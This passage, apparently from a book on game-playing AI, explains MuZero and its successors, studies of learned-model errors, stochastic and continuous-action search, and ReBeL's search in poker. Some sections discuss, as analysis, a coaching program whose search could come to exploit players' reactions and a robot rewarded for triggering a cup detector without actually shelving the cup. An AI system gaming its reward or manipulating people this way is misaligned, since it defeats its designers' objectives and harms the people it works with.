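| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | Not reported |
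| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games but scored below the human tester in six. One of the six was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to complete a long series of steps before earning any points, and MuZero scored zero. This is consistent with how MuZero learns, since its model only has to predict rewards, values and its own choices. If the score never changes during training, that training does almost nothing to make the model represent keys or doors.

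MuZero Reanalyze is a variant that learns more from each game by searching saved positions again with the newest version of the network. The new search is usually better than the original search during the game, so its visit fractions make a better training target, and the variant used them in 80% of updates. It also recalculates the value targets with a recent copy of the network, and it trains on each saved position about 20 times as often as ordinary MuZero.

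The team also tested how far a search could go before errors in the learned model made it useless. The Go network had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it played better with searches 100 times as long and kept pace with AlphaZero, which used the exact rules. In the 2020 announcement, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that increasing the search time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move added more than 1,000 Elo points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional.

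In Atari, longer searches helped much less. The networks had trained with 50 simulations per move. Their scores rose slightly with up to about 100 simulations, then leveled off and declined slightly. The researchers thought the model was probably less accurate for Atari than for Go. Atari games may also need less planning, since MuZero played them well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone.

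Search still mattered during training. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, networks that trained with more simulations per move learned faster and ended with higher scores. When the team replaced MuZero's training method with a standard model-free one, using a network of the same size and no search, the program learned more slowly and reached a much lower score.

### Which reasons remain

The first of the six reasons for calling a classical engine a tool was that it searches using exact rules written by people. AlphaZero kept such rules but replaced the human-written evaluation with a learned one. MuZero's search uses a learned model instead of the rules, so it can be wrong about what follows a move as well as about how good the resulting position is.

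The programmers still set the objective through the environment's rewards, but MuZero's search doesn't use those rewards directly. It looks for paths on which g and f predict a high return, so if g wrongly predicts points for a sequence of moves, the search will favor that sequence. MuZero gets evidence of the error only when it makes those moves and doesn't receive the points.

A person could still read MuZero's recommended move and ignore it, and the parameters can stay fixed after training. But training now depends more on acting, whereas Karnofsky expected a tool to take its data as given. MuZero has to learn from play what each move does, as well as how good positions are. Reanalyze reduces the new play it needs but doesn't eliminate it.

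The biggest change concerns the fourth reason, a search confined to the problem. In AlphaZero the written rules guarantee this, because they can produce only chess positions. MuZero's code doesn't guarantee it. Its hidden states concern only chess because the observations, moves and rewards in its training do, so the limit now comes from the training environment instead of the search.

If someone trained a similar program to coach chess players, its actions would be pieces of advice, its observations would include the player's earlier responses, and its reward would depend on whether the player wins. Some players might ignore advice that looks risky, and some might play worse after criticism. These reactions would affect the reward, so a model that predicts the reward well would have to represent them in some form. The search would then compare pieces of advice by their effect on the player,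 even though no programmer had decided to include a model of the player.

The coaching program learns from what happened after it printed something, so its model would predict the result of printing advice, whether or not the player follows it. A case like Yudkowsky's despairing patient could therefore arise in this model.

The program could learn only about reactions that occurred often enough in training, however, and its designers would still choose what it observes, what it can do and what earns a reward. Grimm and colleagues' results also suggest that a model trained for a single reward leaves out most of the world, since anything that doesn't affect the player's wins could be missing or wrong. Training one model for many different objectives would make such gaps less likely.

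Researchers already train models of much wider environments than a board. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes their use in robots and self-driving cars, where the consequences of an action can depend on what people nearby do. In Oh's general scheme, such a model also has a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into observations such as camera images, so an engineer can look at a future the model predicts. MuZero has no decoder, so anyone who wants to know what its hidden states represent has to investigate them with probes like those researchers used on AlphaZero and Leela.

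## What MuZero's learned model gets right and wrong

MuZero's learned model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect its predictions of rewards, values and move probabilities. Even these predictions can be wrong for moves the program never plays, because no training example shows what follows them and the model has to extrapolate from other moves.

Search makes these extrapolations more dangerous because it favors moves with high estimated values, and some wrong estimates are too high. For example, suppose a position has one familiar move, which the model correctly values at +0.30, and 20 moves that the policy would almost never play, each really worth −0.20. If the model's errors on those 20 moves are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is about a 62% chance that it values at least one of them above the familiar move.

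MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because PUCT favors moves that the policy rates highly, so a search of 50 simulations may never examine most of the 20. The policy saves search time in AlphaZero, and in MuZero it may also keep the search among moves that the model predicts well.

### Errors on moves the policy would not play

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this idea on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They trained MuZero 30 times on each of the first two and 20 times on Breakout. To measure the model's error, they took a real state and a sequence of h actions, and compared the discounted rewards that the actions really earn, u, with the ones that the model predicts, r:

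error = |Σₖ₌₁ʰ γᵏ⁻¹uₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ₌₁ʰ γᵏ⁻¹rᵏ|

When the actions came from MuZero's own play, the error was close to zero for short sequences but grew with their length, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training covered. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

The researchers then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. In all three games and throughout training, the model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to play. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same program learned later. This limits search, which is supposed to find better play than the current policy, because a model that undervalues better play will steer the search away from it.

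To test the model on its own, He and colleagues gave every move the same prior and replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model. The search still worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search using the real game. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Breakout, removing the policy hurt search with the real game at least as much, so the learned model may not be the main cause of the failure. When they restored the policy, search with the learned model played better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was much smaller than with the real game. In Breakout it never beat the policy.

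They also measured the error along the lines that the search explored in Cart Pole. It was smaller when the policy guided the search than when all moves had equal priors, as expected from the explanation above.

These tests are harsher than normal use, since the complete MuZero also has a value network and clearly outplayed its policy alone in all three games. He et al. suspect that the model helps mainly by improving how the program represents values and policies, and only a little by helping it find new plans. That may be true of these games, but it is less plausible for Go, where MuZero kept improving with searches far longer than those used in training.

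### How much the search contributes

If the model supports so little new planning, the search must be useful for something else. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses. During training, the search provides the targets that the policy learns to match, and it chooses the moves that generate new data. After training, it chooses the moves in play. The team switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, simulated robots and 9-by-9 Go. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

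| Targets for the policy | Moves during training | Moves after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead | Policy alone | Policy alone | 46.7% |
| Full search | Policy alone | Policy alone | 68.5% |
| One step of look-ahead | Full search | Policy alone | 66.7% |
| Full search | Full search | Policy alone | 90.3% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from searching during training. Searching afterward helped much only in Go and in Acrobot, the task of swinging a two-jointed arm upright. Search trees only two steps deep during training were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, and depth made little difference in most of the other tasks.

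Using 625 simulations per move, several times the usual number, lowered the median score across the tasks other than Go by 4.7 percentage points. Accumulating model errors could be one reason. But when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real game, the median score rose only about 2 points above normal, so a perfect model would not have helped much in most of these tasks.

The value network had the same weakness as the model. The team tried breadth-first search, which examines every move at one level before going deeper and ignores the policy. Scores collapsed, even when the search used the real game. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, a breadth-first search of five simulations tries each action once and picks the one whose result has the highest value. This played much worse than the policy without search. Since the transitions were exact, the errors must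 have come from the value network, which had seldom been trained on the results of moves that the policy avoids. A program that is given the rules, like AlphaZero, can have this problem too, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

Search did not make up for unfamiliar surroundings either. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested it on mazes of a different kind. With the learned model, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and then hurt badly. When search used the real game instead of the learned model, it helped more and scores began to decline only at 3,125 simulations, but they stayed far below what MuZero would have scored if trained on the new mazes.

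Planners that use more recent models of other kinds also often search more than they need to. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five systems that control simulated robots and similar devices from camera images. Instead of using tree search as MuZero does, these systems sample hundreds of complete action sequences, predict the outcome of each, and sample again near the best ones. For 16 combinations of system and task, the researchers looked for a smaller number of sequences that would succeed about as often as the full number. On average, 30% of the full number was enough, and in 14 of the 16 cases the success rate on new trials was at most 2 points lower. The amount needed ranged from 3.3% to 80%, so no single setting would suit every task.

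On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, the short and full searches chose different actions but both succeeded in 96% of trials. On another task, a system in which a learned policy proposes the actions succeeded in 85% of trials with the full search and 100% with only 3.3% of that search. Longer searches may have led the planner toward actions that its model overvalued, although Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

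### Hidden states that drift apart

The studies so far measured rewards and scores, but others examined the hidden states. The loss does not force the hidden state that g predicts for a later position to match the one that h produces when the program gets there.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, compared the two in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The real state consists of the car's position and speed. The team used hidden states of only four or eight numbers, so that they could project them into three dimensions and plot them.

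The encodings of real states formed a bent and stretched version of the grid of positions and speeds, and states that the car could quickly reach from one another lay close together. MuZero had learned this from rewards alone. But when the researchers used g to predict the hidden states along a successful run, the predictions moved through a completely different region from the encodings of the same run. They saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

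They tried two additions to the loss. A consistency loss penalizes the distance between the predicted hidden state and the encoding of the real state:

l_c = Σₖ ‖h(oₜ₊ₖ) − sᵏ‖²

Training on this term adjusts the predictions to fit the encodings and not the reverse, since otherwise the networks could satisfy it by giving every state the same encoding. The other addition is a decoder d, which has to reconstruct the real observation from the predicted hidden state:

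l_d = Σₖ ‖oₜ₊ₖ − d(sᵏ)‖²

Both additions made MuZero learn MountainCar faster, especially the consistency loss, though ordinary MuZero eventually did just as well. Neither helped in Cart Pole, where rewards are frequent and give the model plenty to learn from.

MuZero can plan well even when its hidden states drift. De Vries and colleagues tested this by giving the trained programs the real state only once every so many steps, so that they had to rely on predictions in between. All versions still solved MountainCar with 10 steps between observations, although they had trained on predictions only three steps ahead. One version with the consistency loss solved it with 200 steps between observations, the length of a whole attempt. These results come from a single run of each version. The prediction function can apparently learn to produce good moves and values from hidden states in both regions.

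The drift is a bigger problem for anyone trying to interpret the search. A probe fit to the encodings of real positions may fail on predicted hidden states, and every hidden state in the tree except the root is predicted.

### Turning hidden states back into boards and screens

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined what MuZero predicts in 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), *Breakout*, *Ms. Pacman* and *Pong*. For each game, they trained a decoder along with MuZero, adding a consistency loss for the Atari games, and compared the decoded pictures with the real boards and screens. Their networks were much smaller than DeepMind's.

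In the two board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for several predicted moves but were blurry by the 20th. The Atari pictures were worse from the start. In *Breakout* the ball was missing even when the decoder worked from the encoding of the real screen, and in *Ms. Pacman* the ghosts were blurred. When Guei and colleagues used the model to predict whole games from the first position, the decoded boards still roughly matched the real games, while the Atari predictions matched for about five steps, the number of steps the model was trained to predict. In all five games, the decoder did worse on positions from the earliest training games, which were unlike the games the finished program played.

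The team also decoded a search tree in Gomoku. Legal positions came out clearly, but the boards were blurred where the search had put a stone on an occupied point or continued after the end of the game. In one line, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favored Black. In 500 games, the predicted values remained accurate for about ten steps beyond the end. Schrittwieser and colleagues had intended this when they trained the model to keep predicting the result of a finished game.

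Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well despite its inaccurate model because the search averages many values. In Go, the value of a single predicted state drifted from the value the network gave the real position, but the average over 15 or 30 successive states was much closer because some values were too high and others too low. These errors behaved like the random part ε in the earlier formula for KataGo. In *Pong*, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors were mostly in one direction, like the shared part b, although they stayed small enough not to affect play.

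This is good evidence about familiar lines of play, but it doesn't show that search corrects the model in general. The comparison needs real positions, so it follows moves that someone played, whereas He and colleagues found the largest errors on moves that MuZero would rarely choose. It also treats the network's own value for the real position as correct. If MuZero misjudged a ring of stones in Go, as KataGo did, and made the same error in both the real and the predicted position, the measured error would be zero.

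In Go and Gomoku, MuZero kept playing better as the search used more simulations. In *Pong*, it already scored about as well as possible. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*, its scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, probably because the errors in long predictions became too large for averaging to remove.

### What a person can check

Unlike AlphaZero's search, MuZero's doesn't evaluate the actual positions reached by playing out a chess line on a board, but those positions still allow a partial check. The user can run h and f on the real position at the end of the line and compare the resulting value with the one from the search. A large difference means the model has gone wrong. Where nobody can write the rules, the only comparable check is to carry out the actions and see what happens, which tests only the line the program chose, and only after it has acted.

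A decoder gives the user an image to check beforehand. If the board looks blurred, that can be a sign that the search has reached a position unlike those in training. Adding a decoder doesn't seem to weaken play much. In Guei and colleagues' tests, MuZero was about 90 Elo points stronger in Go with a decoder than without one, and scored slightly lower in Breakout. Hamrick and colleagues had found that training a model to reconstruct its observations made it slightly more accurate without changing its overall behavior.

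But a bad picture can come from a good model. The Breakout program could hardly have scored as it did without tracking the ball, so its hidden states presumably contained information that the decoder failed to draw. When Guei and colleagues gave the decoder less weight in training, the Breakout pictures became mostly wrong while the scores stayed about the same.

A correct picture can also mislead, because the program may not use what the picture shows. The best evidence comes from a different kind of program. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, much as developers train language models on text. Unlike MuZero, these networks predict the next move from the earlier ones without seeing a board, receiving rewards or searching. In ordinary games, the networks with the most training data predicted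 legal moves more than 99.7% of the time.

The researchers then had an adversary play White against each network. It always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. One network, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in about 39% of games. The figure rose to 86% when games started with 60 random legal moves, which led to positions unlike those in human play. The best networks trained on random games looked just as reliable in ordinary tests, but they made illegal moves against the adversary in at least 97% of games. Many of the networks also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, whereas written rules remain exact in long games and strange positions.

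Each network also had a linear probe that decoded the board from its last layer. In another attack, the adversary chose moves that made the decoded board as wrong as possible. Among the networks with the most training data, more than four-fifths of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so the network played them even though the decoded board was accurate enough to rule them out. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the changes to the last layer that would alter the decoded board had almost nothing in common with those that would alter the next move. An accurate decoded board is therefore not enough to explain a move, though earlier layers may still use the board, and a decoder trained along with MuZero may be tied more closely to its choices.

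A more convincing test would be to change a hidden state so that the decoder draws a different board, such as one with a piece removed, and check whether the predicted value and moves change accordingly. Bush and colleagues did something similar when they altered the routes represented inside their Sokoban network and the player followed the new route. The decoder studies of MuZero compared pictures and scores, which can't establish that the search depends on what a person sees in the picture.

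## Searching with chance events and continuous actions

MuZero's dynamics function g returns exactly one next state for each move, and its search stores a probability for every move on a fixed list. This works for chess and Go. In backgammon, the dice affect what happens next, so one predicted state is not enough. A robot's joint can turn to any angle within its range, so the search cannot list every move. Several later algorithms based on MuZero address these problems, making the method more applicable to machines that act in the physical world.

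### What goes wrong with dice

Suppose a player can either take 2 points or roll a die. A player who rolls sees the result, then bets or passes. A bet wins 6 points if the die shows a six and loses 6 otherwise, while passing earns nothing. A sensible player bets only after a six, so rolling is worth 1/6 × 6 = 1 point on average, and taking the 2 points is better.

MuZero's dynamics function g receives the hidden state and the move "roll", and returns a single state that must represent all six results. The model then learns what follows "bet" from saved games. If the players in those games were sensible, they bet only after a six and always won, so the model predicts 6 points for rolling and then betting. A search that relies on this prediction will roll, as though betting could cause a six.

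*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyzes this kind of error and explains why MuZero still did surprisingly well in some games of chance. The network's estimate for rolling is correct, because it averages over every game in which someone rolled. The error appears one move deeper, where the policy offers some protection. Players bet in only one game out of six, so the bet gets a low prior and a short search may hardly examine it. A longer search is more likely to examine the bet and find the illusory 6 points.

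### Stochastic MuZero

Stochastic MuZero, from 2022, splits every step into the player's move and the chance event. Julian Schrittwieser, one of its designers, explains the method in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022). Between the two parts is the afterstate, the situation after the move but before chance acts. In backgammon, this is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls. The model has five functions:

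s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

asᵏ = φ(sᵏ, aᵏ)

σᵏ, Qᵏ = ψ(asᵏ)

rᵏ⁺¹, sᵏ⁺¹ = g(asᵏ, cᵏ⁺¹)

The first two functions work as they do in MuZero. The function φ predicts the afterstate that follows a move, and ψ estimates the afterstate's value Q and the probability σ of each chance outcome. The function g takes the afterstate and a chance outcome c, and returns the reward and the next hidden state.

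Nobody tells the program what the possible outcomes are. During training, another network, the encoder, receives the observation that followed the chance event and assigns it one of a fixed number of codes. The codes have no meaning at first. Training adds this to MuZero's loss:

l_chance = Σₖ [l^Q(zₜ₊ₖ, Qᵏ) + l^σ(cₜ₊ₖ₊₁, σᵏ) + β‖cₜ₊ₖ₊₁ − cᵉₜ₊ₖ₊₁‖²]

The first term fits the afterstate's value to the same kind of target as the other values. The second fits the predicted probabilities to the codes that the encoder assigned. The third keeps the encoder's raw output cᵉ close to the code chosen for it, and β sets the weight of this term. During a search the next observation doesn't exist yet, so the program draws codes from σ instead of getting them from the encoder.

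The search tree therefore alternates between two kinds of node. At a decision node, the program selects a move with PUCT. At a chance node, it draws a code at random according to the predicted probabilities, because using PUCT there would let the program choose its own dice rolls. In the example, about 100 of every 600 simulations that roll the die will draw a six and win 6 points. In most of the others, the program passes and gets nothing, so the average comes out near 1 and the program takes the 2 points.

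A chance event can be anything the program does not control. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already used learned codes in a tree search, and one of its tests was a version of chess that treated the opponent's replies as part of the environment. Schrittwieser adds that hidden cards can also look like chance to a player who can't see them, although hidden information raises further problems.

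### Results against exact simulators

In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles around a small grid to merge equal ones, and after each move the game adds a tile in a random empty square. The best earlier programs had the game's exact rules available. According to Schrittwieser, Stochastic MuZero had only a learned model but did better than those programs, and far better than MuZero. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports an average of about 510,000 points for Stochastic MuZero, but describes this only as comparable to other learning methods. By either account, having to learn the model did not weaken the program's play much.

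In backgammon, the opponent was the Grandmaster setting of the free program GNU Backgammon, which looks three plies ahead with the exact rules. With about 20 legal moves per turn and 21 distinct rolls of two dice, that is 20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20, or about 3.5 million positions. Stochastic MuZero outplayed it while searching far fewer, and it became stronger with more simulations. (The number of positions is not a measure of total computation, since a large network does a lot of work on each one.)

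Stochastic MuZero also played Go as well as MuZero did. In a summary of the work for the technology site Synced, Hecate He (2022) reported that the algorithm performed about as well as AlphaZero or better.

The learned probabilities can be checked against the real games. In Go, the model put all its probability on a single outcome, which is correct for a game without chance. In backgammon, it spread the probability over 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls, although it was given no information about dice.

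### Sampling the actions

Even if each of a robot's joints has only a few levels of force, there are too many actions to list. A simulated humanoid with 21 joints and five levels of force per joint has 5²¹ possible actions, or about 477 trillion, and MuZero would need a prior for each of them at every node. *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model* (Yang, Wei and Duvaud, 2020) adapted MuZero to continuous actions but tested it on only two tasks with few joints.

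*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions at each new node and searches only those. In most of the paper's control tests, the policy network gave a separate set of probabilities for each joint, so the program could draw a complete action one joint at a time without listing the possible combinations.

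The program usually samples actions that are likely under its policy, so the search must correct for this to avoid counting the policy's probabilities twice. Suppose angles near 10 degrees are twice as likely under the policy as angles near 40. A sample will then contain about twice as many angles near 10. If the search also doubles the prior of each of those angles, the region near 10 gets about four times the weight of the region near 40, instead of twice.

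Sampled MuZero replaces the prior π(a) in PUCT with one proportional to

(β̂(a) / β(a)) · π(a)

where β(a) is the probability of drawing action a and β̂(a) is its actual share of the sample. If the program samples directly from its policy, β equals π and they cancel out, leaving β̂. With 20 different angles in the sample, each then gets a prior of 1/20. The program can also sample more widely than the policy would, and the formula restores the policy's preferences. Hubert and colleagues proved that, as K grows, this kind of estimate approaches the one from considering every action, with a random error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

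Go was a good test because MuZero can list all 362 possible moves (every point on the board, plus passing). With K = 50, Sampled MuZero was nearly as strong as ordinary MuZero. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has 18 actions, sampling three was almost enough, while two were too few. These results come from one training run per setting.

In simulated control, Sampled MuZero did particularly well on the hardest tasks. It learned to control the 21-joint humanoid from camera images alone. With a more complicated humanoid whose actions have 56 numbers, it beat earlier published results with less than a tenth as much practice. Hubert and colleagues also used a benchmark that adds problems common on real machines, such as delays and missing observations. These are the scores for a four-legged robot and a humanoid, on a scale where 1,000 is the maximum:

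| Difficulty | Four-legged robot: Sampled MuZero | Four-legged robot: best other method | Humanoid: Sampled MuZero | Humanoid: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 987 | 866 | 289 | 103 |
| Medium | 946 | 466 | 109 | 1.3 |
| Hard | 348 | 352 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Sampled MuZero clearly outperformed the other methods except under hard conditions, where its advantage on the four-legged robot disappeared and no method could control the humanoid. None of the tests used a physical robot.

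### Very short searches

A robot has little time to search before each command. With only a few simulations, MuZero's search can recommend worse moves than its policy network alone, which also makes it a bad target for training. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give a small example:

| Action | Policy's probability | True value |
|---|---|---|
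| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |

Choosing at random with these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that can try only two actions and always picks the two most likely never finds C and earns 0.

Gumbel MuZero instead adds a random number g(a), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's probability. Taking the single highest total is equivalent to drawing one action from the policy, and taking the n highest is equivalent to drawing n different actions. The program tries these n and then picks the one with the highest

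g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a))

where q(a) is the value it found and σ is any function that increases with q. (This σ has nothing to do with the chance probabilities.) Without the last term, the program would play the action with the highest random total, exactly as if it were drawing from the policy. With this term, another action can overtake that one only if its value is higher. The average result therefore can't be worse than the policy's. In the example, C is among two sampled actions about 49% of the time, so a search that always picked the better of the two would earn about 0.49.

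The guarantee assumes that the values are correct, and a learned model's values may not be, but the method works well in practice. In 9-by-9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. With hundreds of simulations, Gumbel MuZero was at least as good as MuZero. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a version that combines Gumbel sampling with chance nodes.

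### Learning from little data

Physical robots are slow and wear out, so the amount of practice matters as much as the search. *Mastering Atari Games With Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) introduced EfficientZero to reduce the practice needed. After about two hours of play on each game, its median score was 109% of the human tester's and its mean was 194%. MuZero Reanalyze had scored much higher but used about 500 times as many frames.

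EfficientZero makes three main changes to MuZero. It adds a consistency loss like the one de Vries and colleagues tried. It predicts the total reward over several steps, since a model can often predict that a point is coming but not in which frame. It also corrects the value targets for old games, whose moves came from a weaker policy, by using fewer of the old rewards and searching again with the current model.

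In 2024, EfficientZero V2 extended this to continuous control by combining sampled actions with Gumbel search. The paper reports better results than DreamerV3, a leading method of a different kind, on 50 of 66 tasks with limited data. The tasks were Atari games and simulated control, so the results don't show which method would work better on a physical robot.

### Planning without a tree

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that search with a learned model from methods that use one to optimize a sequence of actions or to generate experience for training a policy.

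| Method | Use of the learned model | Before each action |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | Tree search over sampled actions | Searches |
| TD-MPC2 | Improves short sequences of actions | Plans a sequence and carries out its first action |
| DreamerV3 | Trains a policy on imagined experience | Runs the policy once |

TD-MPC2 samples and refines action sequences much as the planners in Li and colleagues' study do. Its sequences are only a few steps long, so it scores each by the predicted rewards plus the value of the last state. Like MuZero, it has no decoder, whereas DreamerV3's model learns to reconstruct its observations. DreamerV3's policy is trained on predicted sequences about 15 steps long and then acts without explicit lookahead.

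It is unclear how much programs gain from planning at the moment they act. In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan and colleagues (2022) found that planning could improve performance considerably, but that well-tuned programs without a model were hard to beat. They also trained a policy to imitate the planner without loss of performance. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) matched MuZero on Atari with a program that learns a model during training but acts directly from its policy network. This fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that search contributes most during training.

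As of 2026, tree search is one of several approaches to control, and not the dominant one. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) survey a field in which researchers increasingly start from large models pretrained on video, including Meta's V-JEPA 2 for planning robot movements. The main unsolved problems they list include prediction errors that accumulate over time and transfer from simulation to real machines. They also criticize inconsistent evaluation, which makes the methods hard to rank.

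Zhang and colleagues offer an alternative for tasks whose rules exist as code. They gave a language-model coding agent the source code of simulated environments, and the agent wrote an ordinary program to perform each task and revised it after trials. These programs matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with much less practice, and people can read their decision rules. A physical robot has no source code for its surroundings, so it would still need an approximate simulator or a learned model.

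### When the output is a motor command

A walking robot needs new commands dozens of times a second, so nobody can review each one. By Karnofsky's formula it is an agent, like Rybka connected to a chess server. The loss of human review matters more for the robot because a wrong motor command can injure someone nearby, while Rybka's mistakes affect only a chess game.

Engineers can replace some of that review with written limits on speed and force and a stop button. Unlike DreamerV3's policy, a tree search can also save the alternatives it considered and their estimated values, so that someone can examine a failure afterward.

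The programmers still set the objective, but a physical robot can be wrong about whether it has met that objective. The rules of chess determine what counts as checkmate, whereas a robot rewarded for putting a cup on a shelf needs a camera or sensor to detect the cup. Training will favor any movement that triggers the detector, even if the cup isn't on the shelf.

The search may extend beyond the physical task, for the same reason as in the chess-coaching example. Suppose a robot hands tools to a mechanic and earns a reward for each one he takes. In Stochastic MuZero, his reaction would be a chance event, perhaps with one code for taking the tool and another for stepping back. Unlike a die roll, his reaction depends on how the robot moves its arm. The model would have to learn this dependence for the robot to do its job well, so a part designed for dice would end up predicting a person's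 behavior.

Developers can still freeze the networks before they put a robot to work, but learning from little data makes it more practical to let the robot keep learning. In DayDreamer, a 2022 project that applied an earlier Dreamer method to physical robots, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back on its feet.

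## Searching with hidden information

In poker, the odds that an opponent who has just raised holds two aces depend on how often she would raise with her other hands. A program that treated her cards as a chance event, like a roll of the dice, would miss this, because the odds of a die don't depend on how people play. AlphaZero's search has no way to represent this information.

### A position without a fixed value

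*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The winner takes one point from the loser, or two if either player chose scissors. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing the first move.

Suppose player 1 has chosen rock. The value of this position depends on how often player 1 would have chosen each move, because player 2 can respond only to those frequencies:

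| How often player 1 chooses rock, paper, scissors | Player 2's best reply | Value to player 1 of having chosen rock | Player 1's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | Paper | −1 | −0.3 |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | Scissors | +2 | −0.6 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | All three are equally good | 0, if player 2 uses the same frequencies | 0 |

In the last row, neither player can gain by changing their frequencies. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the equilibrium result on average, whatever the opponent does.

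Even with perfect equilibrium values, a search like AlphaZero's would find three positions worth 0 each. Those values would give no basis for choosing the 40-40-20 mixture over playing rock every time, which loses a point per game to an opponent who notices.

### Public belief states

Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, avoids this problem by changing what counts as a position. They explain the idea with a simple card game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces 156 probabilities, one for each action with each possible card. The referee looks at her real card and picks an action at random using the probabilities for that card.

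If the players already know each other's policies, they learn nothing new from the announcements, so the two games are strategically the same. But the second game has no private information. Its position, called a public belief state, consists of the betting so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold.

The players update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only three cards, and a player would bet with every king, a third of her jacks and none of her queens. If she checks (declines to bet), she can't have a king, and there is a 60% chance she has a queen and a 40% chance she has a jack. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses a similar three-card game to explain why a value network needs these probabilities for both players. The betting alone doesn't determine a value, and a network given a player's real card would evaluate a position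 the opponent cannot respond to.

The search therefore has to cover hands that the player knows she doesn't hold. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, give the example of a player with two kings. If she searched only positions where she has the kings, the opponent in her search would play as though he could see them.

### How ReBeL searches

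ReBeL's search works out policies for both players at once:

1. Starting from the current public belief state, use the rules to build a tree of possible actions, down to a fixed depth.
2. Give each player a trial policy, with a probability for every action with every possible hand.
3. Follow these policies down the tree, updating the beliefs. At the bottom, a value network takes the beliefs and estimates what each hand is worth to the player holding it.
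4. For each hand and action, calculate the regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by taking that action instead of following the trial policy. Add it to the total from earlier rounds.
5. Make a new trial policy that chooses actions in proportion to their total regret, ignoring negative totals, and go back to step 3.

This is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). For a situation s and action a, the regret in one round is

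r(s, a) = v(s, a) − Σ_b π(s, b) v(s, b)

where v is the value of an action and π is the trial policy. ("Counterfactual" means that v is calculated as if the player had been trying to reach s.) Here are the first rounds in the rock-paper-scissors example, if both players start with equal probabilities:

| Round | Trial policy for rock, paper, scissors | Total regret after the round |
|---|---|---|
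| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | +0.33, −0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 100%, 0%, 0% | +0.33, +0.67, −2 |
| 3 | 33%, 67%, 0% | −0.33, +1, −1.33 |
| 4 | 0%, 100%, 0% | −1.33, +1, +0.67 |

The trial policies jump around and most are easy to beat, but their average approaches 40-40-20. After T rounds, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/√T.

During self-play, ReBeL trains its value network on the value that each search finds for its starting position. It then moves to one of the belief states at the bottom of the search tree and searches again, repeating this until the game ends. In a game with no hidden information, this is close to AlphaZero's method.

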